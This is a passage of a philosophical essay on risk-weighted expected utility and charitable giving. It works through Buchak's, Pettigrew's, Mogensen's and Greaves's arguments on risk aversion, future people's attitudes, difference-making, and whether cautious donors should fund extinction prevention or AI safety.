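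A defender of the principle can ask why those tickets should matter, since the choice makes no difference if one of them comes up. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers that a person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst result is. Suppose again that $0, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 1 and 2, and that r(x) = x^2. In both choices, giving up the chance of $5 million lowers the gamble's value by 0.01, but ticket 100 then pays $1 million instead of nothing. In the first choice, that improvement makes $1 million certain and adds 1 − 0.99^2, or about 0.02, which is more than the loss. In the second, it only raises the chance of winning something from 10% to 11% and adds 0.11^2 − 0.10^2, or about 0.002, which is less than the loss.

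In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends REU against Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who had argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Expected utility theory explains a person's preferences by how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. Buchak adds the person's attitude to risk. Pettigrew now agrees with Buchak that rationality permits many attitudes to risk, and his argument about extinction relies on this claim.

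Philosophers still disagree about the sure-thing principle, but a donor who accepts it can be risk-averse in another way, by maximising the expectation of a concave function of value. This obeys the principle because she is still maximising an ordinary expectation. She can reject the REU version of Pettigrew's argument, but could still reach his conclusion if the function is concave enough.

### Caution on other people's behalf

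*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) illustrates the appeal of risk aversion with a choice of career. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of success in music, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 99% chance of success in law, which would be worth 1. Failure in either is worth 0. Music has the higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.99. But if she weights probabilities by r(x) = x^2, music is worth 0.1 and law about 0.98. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, and that the difference between playing safe and taking the risk is especially vivid because the person has only one life to live.

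Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that, because a donor is choosing between lotteries over other people's welfare rather than her own, she should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

A variation on Sheila's choice supports his conclusion. Suppose a hundred people have the same fatal illness. Sheila can buy 49 courses of a reliable drug and distribute them by lot, or she can fund research with a 50% chance of curing everyone and a 50% chance of curing nobody. She faced the same totals before, so if her k is above about 1.03, her caution about the total leads her to buy the drug. But each patient has a 49% chance of living if she buys the drug and a 50% chance if she funds the research. However risk-averse the patients are, they all want her to fund the research, because nobody prefers a smaller chance of living.

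This is a serious problem for risk-averse giving to people who already exist. Its implications for creating people, as in Sheila's original choice, are less clear, because people who might never exist have no preferences now for her to override.

Repetition also weakens the case for caution in ordinary giving. Buchak points out that attitudes to risk matter most for gambles that happen only once. She compares receiving $4 for certain with a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. A chooser with r(x) = x^2 who values money in proportion to its amount values one toss at $2.50, and so takes the $4. The same chooser values a hundred tosses together at about $472, and so prefers them to a certain $400. A donor who supports many independent projects should therefore treat each one almost as a risk-neutral donor would. But extinction can happen only once, so this argument against caution does not apply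 to it.

Snowden had already argued against risk-averse giving in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences* (2015). He allows that short-term caution might keep a donor motivated to give, but this concerns her psychology, not what is best for the people she helps. Buchak disagrees. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, she defends risk aversion as a good reason to divide donations among charities.

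### Whose attitude counts

Pettigrew makes two arguments, and in both, morality determines how good each outcome is. In one, the donor may use her own attitude to risk, as long as it is reasonable. Pettigrew concludes from this argument that moderately risk-averse donors should choose the Quiet End Foundation, the imaginary charity that works toward a peaceful end for humanity. A risk-neutral donor can accept the same argument and still fund work to prevent extinction.

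The other argument applies to her too, because it requires every donor to use an attitude that combines those of everyone the choice might affect, with extra weight for the cautious ones. Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-averse and expects this to continue. He thinks the combined attitude may well be cautious enough to favor the Quiet End Foundation, whatever the donor's own attitude.

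This second argument develops Buchak's Risk Principle, which holds that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Buchak's reason is that the other person could then never fairly complain that the choice was too risky. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. He needs everyone's permission to drive them anyway, but he doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all of them would have preferred to take the risk.

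Buchak admits that she does not know why complaints that a choice was reckless should count for more than complaints that it was too timid, but she thinks that ordinary practice treats them that way. She thinks caution is the default attitude to risk, whereas no flavor of ice cream is the default, so someone buying ice cream for a friend may choose chocolate on the slightest evidence that the friend prefers it.

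Nobody knows the attitudes of people who have not been born, so Buchak concludes that choices that mainly affect future people should be very risk-averse. She applies this to a simplified choice about climate policy. Without limits on emissions, there is a 5% chance of warming by six degrees, in which case future people would lose 10,000 units each and present people 1,000. If that warming doesn't happen, everyone gains 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of warming to 1% but removes the gain.

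Risk-neutral future people would prefer no limits, because having no limits is worth −25 to them on average and having limits is worth −100. Future people who are even very mildly cautious, with k above about 1.18, would prefer limits. Present people have less to lose and would not prefer limits until k was almost 10. Buchak argues that future people's interests must weigh heavily enough to settle the matter in favor of limits.

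Buchak's principle has less clear implications for extinction than for climate policy. In the climate example, future people exist under both policies, and the worst outcome is the same for everyone it harms. If extinction is the worst outcome for humanity, a duty to be very cautious usually favors preventing it, but if a long miserable future is possible, the same duty may favor letting humanity go extinct. Buchak is also considering people who live in the next 200 years or so, whereas almost all the value in Pettigrew's model lies much further in the future.

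### Hikers on a rope

Pettigrew supports the idea with a story about eight hikers roped together below a summit. The leader must decide whether to continue up a dangerous stretch, where a fall would badly injure all of them, or lead everyone down safely. She can't consult the others, but she knows them well. They agree on the value of each outcome and on the odds, but five would continue, while the other three, who are more averse to risk, would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, so each cautious hiker's preference must get more weight than each of the others'.

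Pettigrew does not accept Buchak's principle as it stands, because it assumes that anyone whose attitude to risk is unknown has the most cautious reasonable one. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a risk, Pettigrew thinks it would be strange for the acquaintance to blame someone who took it on their behalf. He would let evidence about people's attitudes count even when it falls short of knowledge, while still giving more weight to the cautious possibilities. He applies the same idea to groups, so he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if its most risk-averse citizens reasonably oppose them.

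Pettigrew also limits the principle to choices that might cause harm. For example, someone booking a holiday for two may choose a city that could be either good or wonderful over one that will certainly be very good, even if her companion is cautious. Pettigrew accepts that the question is difficult when different people will exist depending on how the future goes, but claims that a risk that would be wrong for each possible population considered alone is also wrong when nobody knows which population will exist.

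He suggests one way to combine attitudes, which is to take a weighted average of everyone's risk functions:

r_G(x) = λ₁r₁(x) + λ₂r₂(x) + … + λₙrₙ(x)

The weights λ add up to 1, and more risk-averse people get larger ones. This suggestion undermines Pettigrew's conclusion in his own model. Suppose that almost everyone has the risk function x^2 and the rest are risk-neutral. Near zero, x^2 is so flat that the average depends almost entirely on the risk-neutral people. If they have more than about 1.8% of the total weight, the average favors preventing extinction. If everyone else instead has k = 2.6, the threshold rises only to about 2.3%. Evidence that most people are risk-averse is compatible with a risk-neutral minority of that size.

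Averaging exponents instead of functions would give the opposite result. A group with 98% of its weight at k = 2 and 2% at k = 1 has an average exponent of 1.98, well above the break-even exponent of 1.41 in Pettigrew's model. He offers his formula only as an illustration and leaves the choice of method open. Under that formula, though, cautious people could outnumber the others by a wide margin without their attitude deciding the result.

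Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the hiking example supports giving extra weight to caution. They suggest that people want the leader to turn back because she would otherwise expose others to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits other cases. If a patient has agreed to a risky operation that is beneficial in expectation, the surgeon may perform it even if she doesn't know his attitude to risk. Someone may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, although the friend might be risk-averse, because no harm can result. Pettigrew gets the right answer about the raffle only by adding his restriction to harm, so Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it more natural to appeal to harm directly. They do not claim that there is a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent, only that such a duty explains the intuitions better.

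If they are right about the hikers, the story does not support hastening extinction. The leader can lead everyone back down without hurting anybody, but a realistic attempt to end humanity would kill people who had not agreed to it.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also mention more even-handed ways to respect other people's attitudes. One rule counts an option as better only if it is better under every reasonable attitude. If reasonable exponents run from 1 to 2.6, this rule cannot rank Pettigrew's two charities, because risk-neutral and very cautious donors disagree about them. But it supports prevention in the stipulated AI case with a 1% chance of misery, because the break-even exponent there is about 3.8, which is above that range.

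### When the choice determines the attitude

A choice about the far future affects which people will exist, and so what attitudes to risk they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the difficulty this creates with a woman deciding when to have a child. If she has a child now, in her turbulent twenties, the child will have either a very happy or a very unhappy life, with equal probability, and will grow up to be risk-averse. If she waits until her stable thirties, she will have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk.

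Suppose, for illustration, that the very happy life is worth 100, the very unhappy one −100, and the satisfactory one 10. Suppose also that the cautious child's risk function is x^2 and the bold child's is the square root of x.

| Option | Value by the cautious child's attitude | Value by the bold child's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child now | −50 | 41 |
| Have a child later | 10 | 10 |

If she has a child now, the only child affected is cautious, and that child's attitude favors waiting. If she waits, the only child affected likes risk, and that child's attitude favors having had a child earlier. So whichever she chooses, she ought to have chosen the other. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it especially strange that she would act wrongly by waiting and having a child with a guaranteed satisfactory life, simply because that child likes risk.

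She could instead judge each option by the attitude of the child who would then exist. Having a child now would be worth −50 and waiting would be worth 10, so she should wait. But this rule fails in another of their cases. A parent can raise a child in a quiet suburb, where the child will become cautious, or in a city, where the child will become bold. Either child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but either kind of life would be slightly better in the suburb.

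If the suburb adds 10 units to every outcome, its gamble is worth −40 under the cautious child's risk attitude, while the city's is worth 41 under the bold child's. Under the rule, the parent must choose the city, even though the suburb offers better lives at the same odds. She must also use different risk functions for different options, which REU does not allow.

Pettigrew avoids these puzzles only if every possible population would be cautious enough to reach the same verdict. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it unlikely that all of them would be risk-averse, and add that the puzzles would return if some were more cautious than others. In Pettigrew's model, a population with an exponent of 1.3 would favor preventing extinction and one with an exponent of 1.5 would oppose it, though both are risk-averse.

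### Respecting persons and maximising the total

Even when a choice doesn't affect who exists, it is unclear how to combine people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew combines their risk functions and applies the result to total welfare. A second method evaluates each person's prospect using that person's own attitude, then adds up the results. Mogensen argues that anyone who wants to respect other people's attitudes should use the second method, and that a donor who cares only about outcomes can't use it.

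He gives the Allais payoffs to two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who have the same risk function and the same level of wealth, and value money in the same way.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1 million |
| Gamble F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 |

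Gamble F gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million, the prospects that people with Allais's preferences choose. Gamble E gives each of them the prospect they would reject. With r(x) = x^2 and the same values for money as before, the two gambles compare as follows.

| | Afryea's prospect | Beom-seok's prospect | Sum of the prospects | REU of total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
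| Gamble E | 0.990 | 0.012 | 1.002 | 1.02 |
| Gamble F | 1.000 | 0.020 | 1.020 | 1.02 |

Both people prefer F, so adding up their prospects also favors F. But whichever ticket comes up, the gambles produce the same amounts of welfare and differ only in who gets them. Someone who cares only about how good outcomes are, and doesn't mind who gets what, must be indifferent between the gambles. Mogensen concludes that a strict preference for F must rest on something other than the value of outcomes. He thinks this preference fits best with a Kantian morality that requires people to justify their acts to each person affected, the kind of concern that also motivates Buchak's principle.

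Cibinel describes a more general result. Under weak assumptions, a planner who always follows unanimous preferences and respects statewise dominance (preferring options that do better however the world turns out) must rank policies by adding up quantities whose expected values individuals maximise. People with Allais's preferences do not maximise any such expected value, so a planner who acts for them cannot always follow both rules.

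Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a similar case to pose a dilemma. If someone's attitude to risk is only a judgment about how to pursue her goals, as Buchak believes, it doesn't reflect her interests, and a donor has little reason to adopt it. If it does reflect her interests, then F is better for both people, even though an impartial observer would find the two gambles equally good. They think the best response is to deny that attitudes to risk reflect people's interests.

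### Overriding what everyone prefers

Pettigrew had already considered the objection that his approach may override unanimous preferences. He replied with an example in which a fair coin toss determines the payoffs to Ann, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, whose exponent is 1.4.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the gamble | Ann 12, Bob 0 (total 12) | Ann −8, Bob 0 (total −8) |
| Bob takes the gamble | Ann 1, Bob 12 (total 13) | Ann 1, Bob −8 (total −7) |

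Ann would rather take the gamble, which is worth 2 to her, than get 1 for certain. Bob also prefers that she take it, because he then gets 0, while taking it himself is worth about −0.42 to him. Yet the total is higher if Bob takes it, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Any plausible theory that aims at the greatest total, including expected value, therefore goes against what both of them want. Pettigrew concludes that this fault is not specific to risk-averse ethics.

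His reply works for this example but not for Sheila's hundred patients. Funding the research, which the patients prefer, also has the higher expected value, so only her risk aversion about the total leads her to override them. The drug doesn't guarantee more survivors either, since the research would save 51 more people than the drug if it succeeded. Risk-averse totalism therefore conflicts with unanimous preferences in some cases where risk-neutral totalism doesn't.

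Mogensen makes a different objection, that a duty based on respect for people's attitudes can't permit overriding those people. He does not assume that overriding people is always wrong. Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, answers that the donor has to justify to the people affected only her choice of attitude to risk, not the act itself. He compares this with a case about beliefs, in which two people with the same evidence might reasonably disagree about whether the stock market will rise. Under totalism, someone who acts for them should maximise welfare, but totalism doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, so she may look for probabilities that she can justify to both. Pettigrew thinks the donor can choose an attitude to risk in the same way, without valuing anything except welfare.

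If everyone then complains that she rejected the option they all preferred, Pettigrew would have her reply that they were solving a different problem, since each was considering their own welfare and she was considering everyone's total welfare.

Mogensen does not accept this. If the good of outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and it favors no particular attitude to risk, then nothing requires the donor to adopt other people's attitudes. A duty to adopt them must come from respect for those people, and he finds it implausible that respecting them would allow the donor to ignore their shared preference for gamble F. The donor could defend E by saying that it maximizes the REU of total welfare, but that would be equally true whatever attitudes Afryea and Beom-seok had, so the defense is not sensitive to them.

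Mogensen has the stronger argument. Pettigrew shows that totalism does not specify an attitude to risk, but this means that it permits many attitudes, not that it requires a particular one. A donor may have a good reason to adopt other people's attitudes, but that reason does not come from totalism.

### People who may never exist

Adding up individual prospects is also difficult when the choice affects who exists. Calculating REU requires a value for every possible outcome, and Mogensen holds that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she never exists. On this view, the prospect of anyone who might never exist has no REU, and neither does a sum that includes it. This applies to almost everyone who might live after a narrowly avoided extinction.

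A donor could respect the risk attitudes only of people who will exist whatever she does, and rely on impersonal reasons for everyone else. Mogensen considers this reasonable, but it makes respect for risk attitudes nearly irrelevant to the distant future.

Some philosophers instead assign zero welfare to people who never exist, which Mogensen finds as implausible as assigning a temperature to logic. In Pettigrew's model, this assumption would also lead a donor with almost no risk aversion to prefer extinction. Suppose that 10^100 different populations could live in the long happy future, all equally likely, and another 10^100 in the miserable one. Each possible person is then almost certain never to exist. Risk aversion discounts each small chance of happiness far more heavily than it discounted the happy future as a whole, but does not do the same to each small chance of misery. As a result,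 the break-even exponent falls from about 1.4 to about 1.02.

Mogensen also tests a compromise. For each possible population, it adds up the members' prospects, assuming that this population will exist. It then applies REU again to these sums. He credits Timothy Luke Williamson with a counterexample in which there are three equally likely states, everyone has the risk function x^2, and the choice is whether Csaba will exist in state 3 with a mildly good life.

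| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never exists, or 1 |

If Csaba does not exist in state 3, each state has a different population. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, and their REU is 4 + (2/3)^2 × 6, or about 6.67. If he does exist there, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the rule first calculates each member's prospect across those two states. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, worth 0.25. The sum, 5.25, replaces the two states' totals of 10 and 11, so the final value is 4 + (2/3)^2 × 1.25, or about 4.56.

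The rule therefore treats an extra happy life as a loss, although nobody else is worse off, because it applies risk aversion twice, once within the population and once between populations. A donor using expected value could group states in this way without changing the result, but a donor using REU could not. Mogensen knows of no principle that respects individual attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

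### A donor's own caution

These objections count against a duty to adopt future people's attitudes to risk, but Pettigrew's argument from the donor's own attitude doesn't depend on that duty. It assumes only that a reasonable person may bring her own attitude to risk to moral choices. Snowden denies this, and the case of the hundred patients is a strong reason to agree with him about choices made for people who already exist. The case gives less support for forbidding risk aversion about how many people will come to exist, and the arguments about unborn people's attitudes don't show that it is forbidden. A donor may therefore still be permitted to be risk-averse about humanity's future, but other donors need not follow her.

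If donors may each act on their own attitude to risk, they can work against each other. Suppose two donors accept all of Pettigrew's figures, but one has an exponent of 1.2 and the other 1.6. The first gives to prevent extinction and the second gives the same amount to hasten it, so their gifts cancel out. Both would have preferred that the money had gone to saving sick children. Donors who maximise expected value can also work against each other if their probabilities differ, but they can hope to resolve that disagreement with better evidence. Buchak sees little hope that people will converge on a single attitude to risk.

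Governments may have less freedom than private donors. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that elected representatives and legal proxies might have to consider the risk attitudes of the people they act for. Citizens alive now exist whatever their government decides, so the problem of undefined prospects does not arise for them. For many of them, extinction in the near future would mean an early death. If they are risk-averse and will probably survive, they should value a small reduction in that danger at more than its expected benefit. Respecting their caution would then give officials a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on whether the distant future will be good.

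## Wanting to be sure of making a difference

Many donors who decline to fund AI safety are worried about their own money achieving nothing, rather than about how risky humanity's future is. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this attitude with the example of Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She accepts that work against extinction does the most good in expectation, but thinks her gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. She could instead fund a health charity that is far more likely to do a modest amount of good.

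Suppose that success would save 10^24 lives, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future beings. Evie's gift would then save one life in expectation, whereas $1,000 spent on malaria nets would save a quarter of a life by the estimate they use. Now suppose that Evie uses r(x) = x^2 to evaluate the number of lives she herself might save. If the nets have a one-in-four chance of saving one life, they are worth about 0.06 lives to her, while the work against extinction is worth a trillionth of a trillionth of a life. Any exponent above about 1.03 would make her choose the nets. About the same slight caution leads Sheila to choose 49 certain lives.

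### From outcomes to differences

A donor with difference-making risk aversion starts by fixing a *default*, which is what she would do if she did "nothing". She then considers each possible *state*, a description of everything she is uncertain about that settles how both the default and her action would turn out. In each state, she subtracts one value from the other:

difference = value of the world if she acts − value of the world under the default

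Finally, she applies a risk-averse rule to these differences rather than to the values of whole worlds. If the rule is REU, she ranks the differences from most harmful to most beneficial and weights them as she would weight outcomes. The default makes a difference of zero in every state, so it is always worth zero.

This rule explains why many donors split their money between charities. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Mustafa is choosing between a charity that distributes malaria nets and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Suppose these chances are independent, and giving his whole budget to a charity that works would add 100 units of welfare. If r(x) = x^2, giving everything to one charity is worth 25 units. If he splits the money equally, he has a 75% chance of adding at least 50 units and a 25%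 chance of adding 100, which is worth about 31 units. He would split it even if one charity, when it worked, did nearly 50% more good than the other.

The difference a donor makes is the difference between how the world goes if they act and how it would go if they didn't, however directly they take part. Greaves and colleagues describe Jacinta, who dives into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah, a better rescuer, can get there. Although she may pull the child out, the difference she makes is negative if the child would have been safer with Abdullah. In a talk on the paper, Greaves applies the same point to careers. An animal lover might do more for animals by working in a bank and paying for three shelter workers than by working in the shelter herself.

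Subtracting the default outcome also removes everything that would be the same whether or not the donor gives. A donor who cares only about the difference she makes therefore doesn't need to know how well people lived in the Bronze Age, as she would if she applied a curve to total welfare.

### The two grants

In the standard comparison, grant B adds 10,000 units of welfare in every state, so it is still worth 10^4. Grant A lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. In the simplest way of describing the states, humanity's fate is the same with or without the grant in all but one millionth of cases, and in those cases the grant saves it. The difference is therefore 10^16 with a probability of 10^-6, and zero otherwise. With r(x) = x^2, this is worth

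(10^-6)^2 × 10^16 = 10^4

The two grants are exactly equal in value. If the donor applied the same risk function to outcomes and the probability of survival were 0.9, she would value grant A at 1.8 × 10^10, almost two million times as much. The next table gives the value of grant A for other exponents.

| k | Risk aversion about outcomes (survival at 0.9) | Risk aversion about the donor's difference |
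|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1.6 | 15 billion | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 18 billion | 10,000 |
| 2.6 | 22 billion | 2.5 |

Within the reasonable range, grant A in this table becomes more valuable as the donor becomes more cautious about outcomes. But its value falls as the donor becomes more cautious about the difference they make, so quickly that at k = 2.6 they should prefer creating three happy lives for certain to making grant A.

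Both calculations measure how much the risk function rises when a probability goes up by one in a million. When the donor considers outcomes, the probability of survival goes from 0.9 to 0.900001. The risk function is steep there, and the grant's value is roughly proportional to the size of the change. When she considers differences, the probability of having saved humanity goes from 0 to 0.000001. A risk-averse function is flattest at that end, and a power function raises that probability to the power k. In effect, she values the grant as a donor who is risk-averse about outcomes would if humanity had no other chance of surviving.

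This result doesn't depend on REU. Greaves and colleagues also consider an agent who maximises the expected square root of the difference she makes. By that rule, grant A is worth 10^-6 × √10^16 = 100, and grant B is worth √10^4, which is also 100. When the square root applied to total welfare instead, grant A was 20,000 times as good.

The distinction between outcomes and the difference one makes also matters for people who ignore very small probabilities. Greaves and colleagues point out that the tiny probability in Evie's case is her chance of making a difference, not the chance of extinction. Someone who ignores all chances below one in 100,000 will give grant A no value if she applies that rule to the difference she makes, but if she applies it to outcomes, she can't ignore a 10% chance of extinction.

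In her talk, Greaves uses AI safety as the example of work that almost certainly does no good and has a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount. That fairly describes its effect on extinction, but some safety research may also make the AI systems people already use more reliable. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference would judge such research mainly by these smaller, likelier benefits. If a project had a 50% chance of adding 50,000 units of welfare in the next few years, that alone would be worth 12,500 units to her at k = 2, which is more than grant A's effect on extinction would be worth to her.

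### When the rest of the world is certain

In Sheila's original choice, the welfare N in the rest of the world is certain, so both attitudes rank her options the same way. With r(x) = x^2, her options are worth N + 49 and N + 25 if she considers outcomes, and 49 and 25 if she considers differences.

If N is uncertain, the two attitudes can disagree even when extinction is not involved. Suppose that N is equally likely to take any value from zero to a million, independently of whether the risky option works. The differences Sheila could make are the same as before, so she still chooses the safe option if she is averse to risk about her own difference. If she is averse to risk about outcomes, she should choose the risky option, because it adds just under 50 to the REU of the world, while the safe one adds 49.

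An outcome-averse chooser gives extra welfare more weight than its probability if the world is going badly, and less if it is going well. Her gamble could succeed in either kind of world, so these effects nearly cancel out when the range of possible worlds is wide compared with the gamble. This supports Greaves's claim that aversion to risk about total value does not, in general, give donors a reason to divide their donations.

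Some philosophers use regret to explain Allais's puzzle, and it might also explain why Sheila plays safe. In his forum post *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, Pettigrew suggests that Sheila the birdwatcher would feel terrible if she took the risky option and saw no birds. If that feeling lowers the value of the outcome for her by more than two units, playing safe maximises her expected value even if she isn't risk-averse. But Sheila the donor would have to count her own regret as equal to the loss of more than two happy lives. For regret to justify choosing grant B over grant A, a donor's regret at having achieved nothing would have to be as bad as the loss of about ten billion happy lives.

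### Defaults, states and accidents

The rule gives an answer only if the donor says what counts as doing nothing. In the talk, Greaves suggests leaving the money in the bank or spending it on very expensive coffee. Those options work well enough for someone deciding whether to make a new gift, but less well for someone who already gives.

Suppose a donor with k = 2.6 has been funding grant A, which supports work against extinction, by standing order and is thinking of switching to grant B. If her default is to keep the money, B is worth 10,000 and A is worth 2.5, so she should switch. If her default is to let the standing order continue, staying with A is worth zero. Switching would add 10,000 units in most states but lose humanity's future in one state in a million, so it is worth about minus 26 billion and she should keep funding A. The recommendation changes only because the default does,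 since her beliefs, values and aversion to risk are the same in both cases.

Greaves and colleagues accept a "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument. They add that if no coherent baseline exists, or if the baseline isn't morally significant, that is a reason to reject any attitude that depends on it. The donor could avoid a baseline by comparing each pair of options directly, but they note that this would make her preferences cyclic. They also doubt that people mean this kind of comparison when they talk about wanting to make a difference.

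The donor needs to know more than that grant A raises the probability of survival from 0.9 to 0.900001. She also needs to know how humanity's fate with the grant is related to its fate without it. The calculation above assumed that the two fates are the same except in the one case in a million where the grant saves humanity. Suppose instead that funding the grant changes history so much that the two fates are independent. There is then about a 9% chance that humanity survives only if she acts, and about the same chance that it survives only if she doesn't. At k = 2, the risk-weighted difference is about minus 1.6 × 10^15. An outcome-averse donor would still value the grant at 1.8 × 10^10, because independence doesn't change the probability of survival with or without the grant.

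Even a small act does seem likely to change who is born later. In introducing their interview with Greaves, Wiblin and Harris describe a customer who goes back to a coffee counter because the barista gave her a dollar too little in change. She delays the people in line, one of them later conceives a different child than they otherwise would have, and in time almost everyone in future generations is a different person. One of those people might cause a catastrophe or prevent one.

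Greaves isn't troubled by this in most everyday decisions, because the unforeseeable good effects more or less cancel out the equally plausible bad ones. That works for someone who maximises expected value, but not for someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes, because she gives a possible loss more weight than an equally likely gain. At k = 2, grant B would be no better than keeping the money if it had a one-in-two-trillion chance of accidentally causing extinction and the same chance of accidentally preventing it.

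A donor who takes such accidents into account will therefore rarely find anything better than the default. To avoid this, she can leave out effects she has no particular reason to expect in either direction, and match the states so that the accidents happen equally whether or not she acts. This is an extra assumption, because risk aversion does not itself require her to ignore them.

She might also count lowering the risk as making a difference. Evie's gift would then make a difference even if humanity would have survived anyway, just as a seatbelt makes a passenger safer on a journey without a crash. If each state specifies only the probability of extinction, and not whether it happens, grant A makes the same difference of 10^10 units of expected value in every state, so risk aversion doesn't reduce its value. If the donor thinks the grant is equally likely to lower the risk by two in a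 million or to have no effect, it is worth 5 × 10^9 at k = 2, still far more than grant B. Her objection to extinction work therefore depends on wanting to actually save humanity, not just to make its survival more likely.

### When safety work backfires

There are specific reasons to expect some harmful effects. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful, which attracts investment and may bring dangerous systems sooner. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. The method made models better at following instructions, but also much more attractive as products. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether it has reduced the danger overall.

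Suppose that grant A still has a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity, but also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. Its expected value falls by only a thousandth, from 10 billion units to 9.99 billion. Its value to an outcome-averse donor also falls by a thousandth, because she considers only the overall change in the probability of survival.

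For a donor who is averse to risk about her own difference, the worst possible result is now that she caused human extinction. At k = 2, the chance of causing it costs her

[1 − (1 − 10^-9)^2] × 10^16 ≈ 2 × 10^7

The chance of saving humanity is still worth only 10^4, so the grant's total value is about minus 20 million. She should keep her money, even though success is a thousand times more likely than disaster.

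As in Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction, the rule drastically shrinks the weight of an unlikely benefit but multiplies the weight of an unlikely harm by about k. If d is the chance of saving humanity and b is the chance of causing extinction, the grant is better than doing nothing only if d^k is greater than about k × b. For grant A, the largest acceptable chance of backfiring is as follows.

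| k | Largest acceptable chance of causing extinction | How much likelier success must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | equally likely |
| 1.6 | 1 in 6.4 billion | 6,400 times |
| 2 | 1 in 2 trillion | 2 million times |
| 2.6 | 1 in 10^16 | 10 billion times |

If the grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of backfiring, a donor with k above about 1.47 rejects it, and that threshold is below the exponent of 1.6 that Pettigrew calls moderate. The one-in-a-billion figure is only an assumption, but few people could claim to know that an AI safety project is more than a thousand times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it. For this kind of donor, a remote possibility of doing harm can therefore be a stronger objection than the near certainty of doing nothing. Without that possibility, grant A is worth little to her but is still better than keeping the money.

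### A donor and a government

The value of a project to a difference-averse chooser also depends on how large a change she can make. Suppose a government can lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point, 10,000 times as much as grant A does, at 10,000 times the cost. With the same budget, it could instead fund 10,000 copies of grant B, which would add 10^8 units for certain.

At k = 2, the government's chance of making the difference is worth (0.01)^2 × 10^16 = 10^12 units. This makes preventing extinction 10,000 times as good as the alternative, whereas the two options were equally good for the single donor.

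| k | Value of prevention relative to the certain benefit, for one donor | The same ratio for the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1.6 | 250 | 63,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2.6 | 0.00025 | 630 |

Someone who maximises expected value gets the same ratio at either scale, because the probability and the cost increase by the same factor. Under a power function, multiplying the probability by 10,000 multiplies its weight by 10,000^k, so the larger actor gets more value from each dollar. At k = 2.6, about 180 donors acting as a single donor would be enough to make prevention better than the certain benefit, if their reductions in risk added up.

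The danger of backfiring is also less likely to rule out a large project. If the government's project is a thousand times as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, as in the donor's case, it has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction. With an exponent of k = 2, the project is still worth about 8 × 10^11 units, but a government with an exponent above about 2.3 should reject it. A cautious government could therefore still do nothing about a danger that its project would probably reduce.

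Even a difference-averse actor that could remove the whole risk would value doing so at less than its expected benefit. If humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct, removing the risk adds 10^15 units in expectation. With k = 2, an outcome-averse actor values this at 1.9 × 10^15, but a difference-averse one values it at only 10^14, because there is a 90% chance that humanity would have survived anyway. Both actors would assign the same value to a project that was sure to save humanity from otherwise certain extinction.

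A donor might ask whether to consider only her own gift or everything that people working against extinction achieve together. Ten thousand donors could each judge grant A no better than grant B, although together they could lower the risk by a percentage point. If they cared about the difference they made as a group, they would reason as the government does. Greaves and colleagues wonder why the group should be these particular people rather than everyone. They suspect that this reasoning leads from caring about making a difference back to caring about how good the world is, which their published abstract describes as the more fundamental aim of benevolence.

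## Whether caring about one's own difference can be defended

Greaves and colleagues claim that a donor who is risk-averse about the difference she makes is not being benevolent. They do not claim that she is irrational or that she always acts wrongly. As they use the word, a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. Many donors who want to be sure of making a difference think of themselves as benevolent in this sense, and would be troubled to learn that their preferences sometimes favor the worse option.

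### Preferring a worse prospect

Suppose that without the donor the world will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. She can choose a steady act, which adds 5 in either case, or a corrective act, which adds 16 if the world would have been worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it would have been worth 10. The table shows the resulting totals and the two risk-weighted values for r(x) = x^2.

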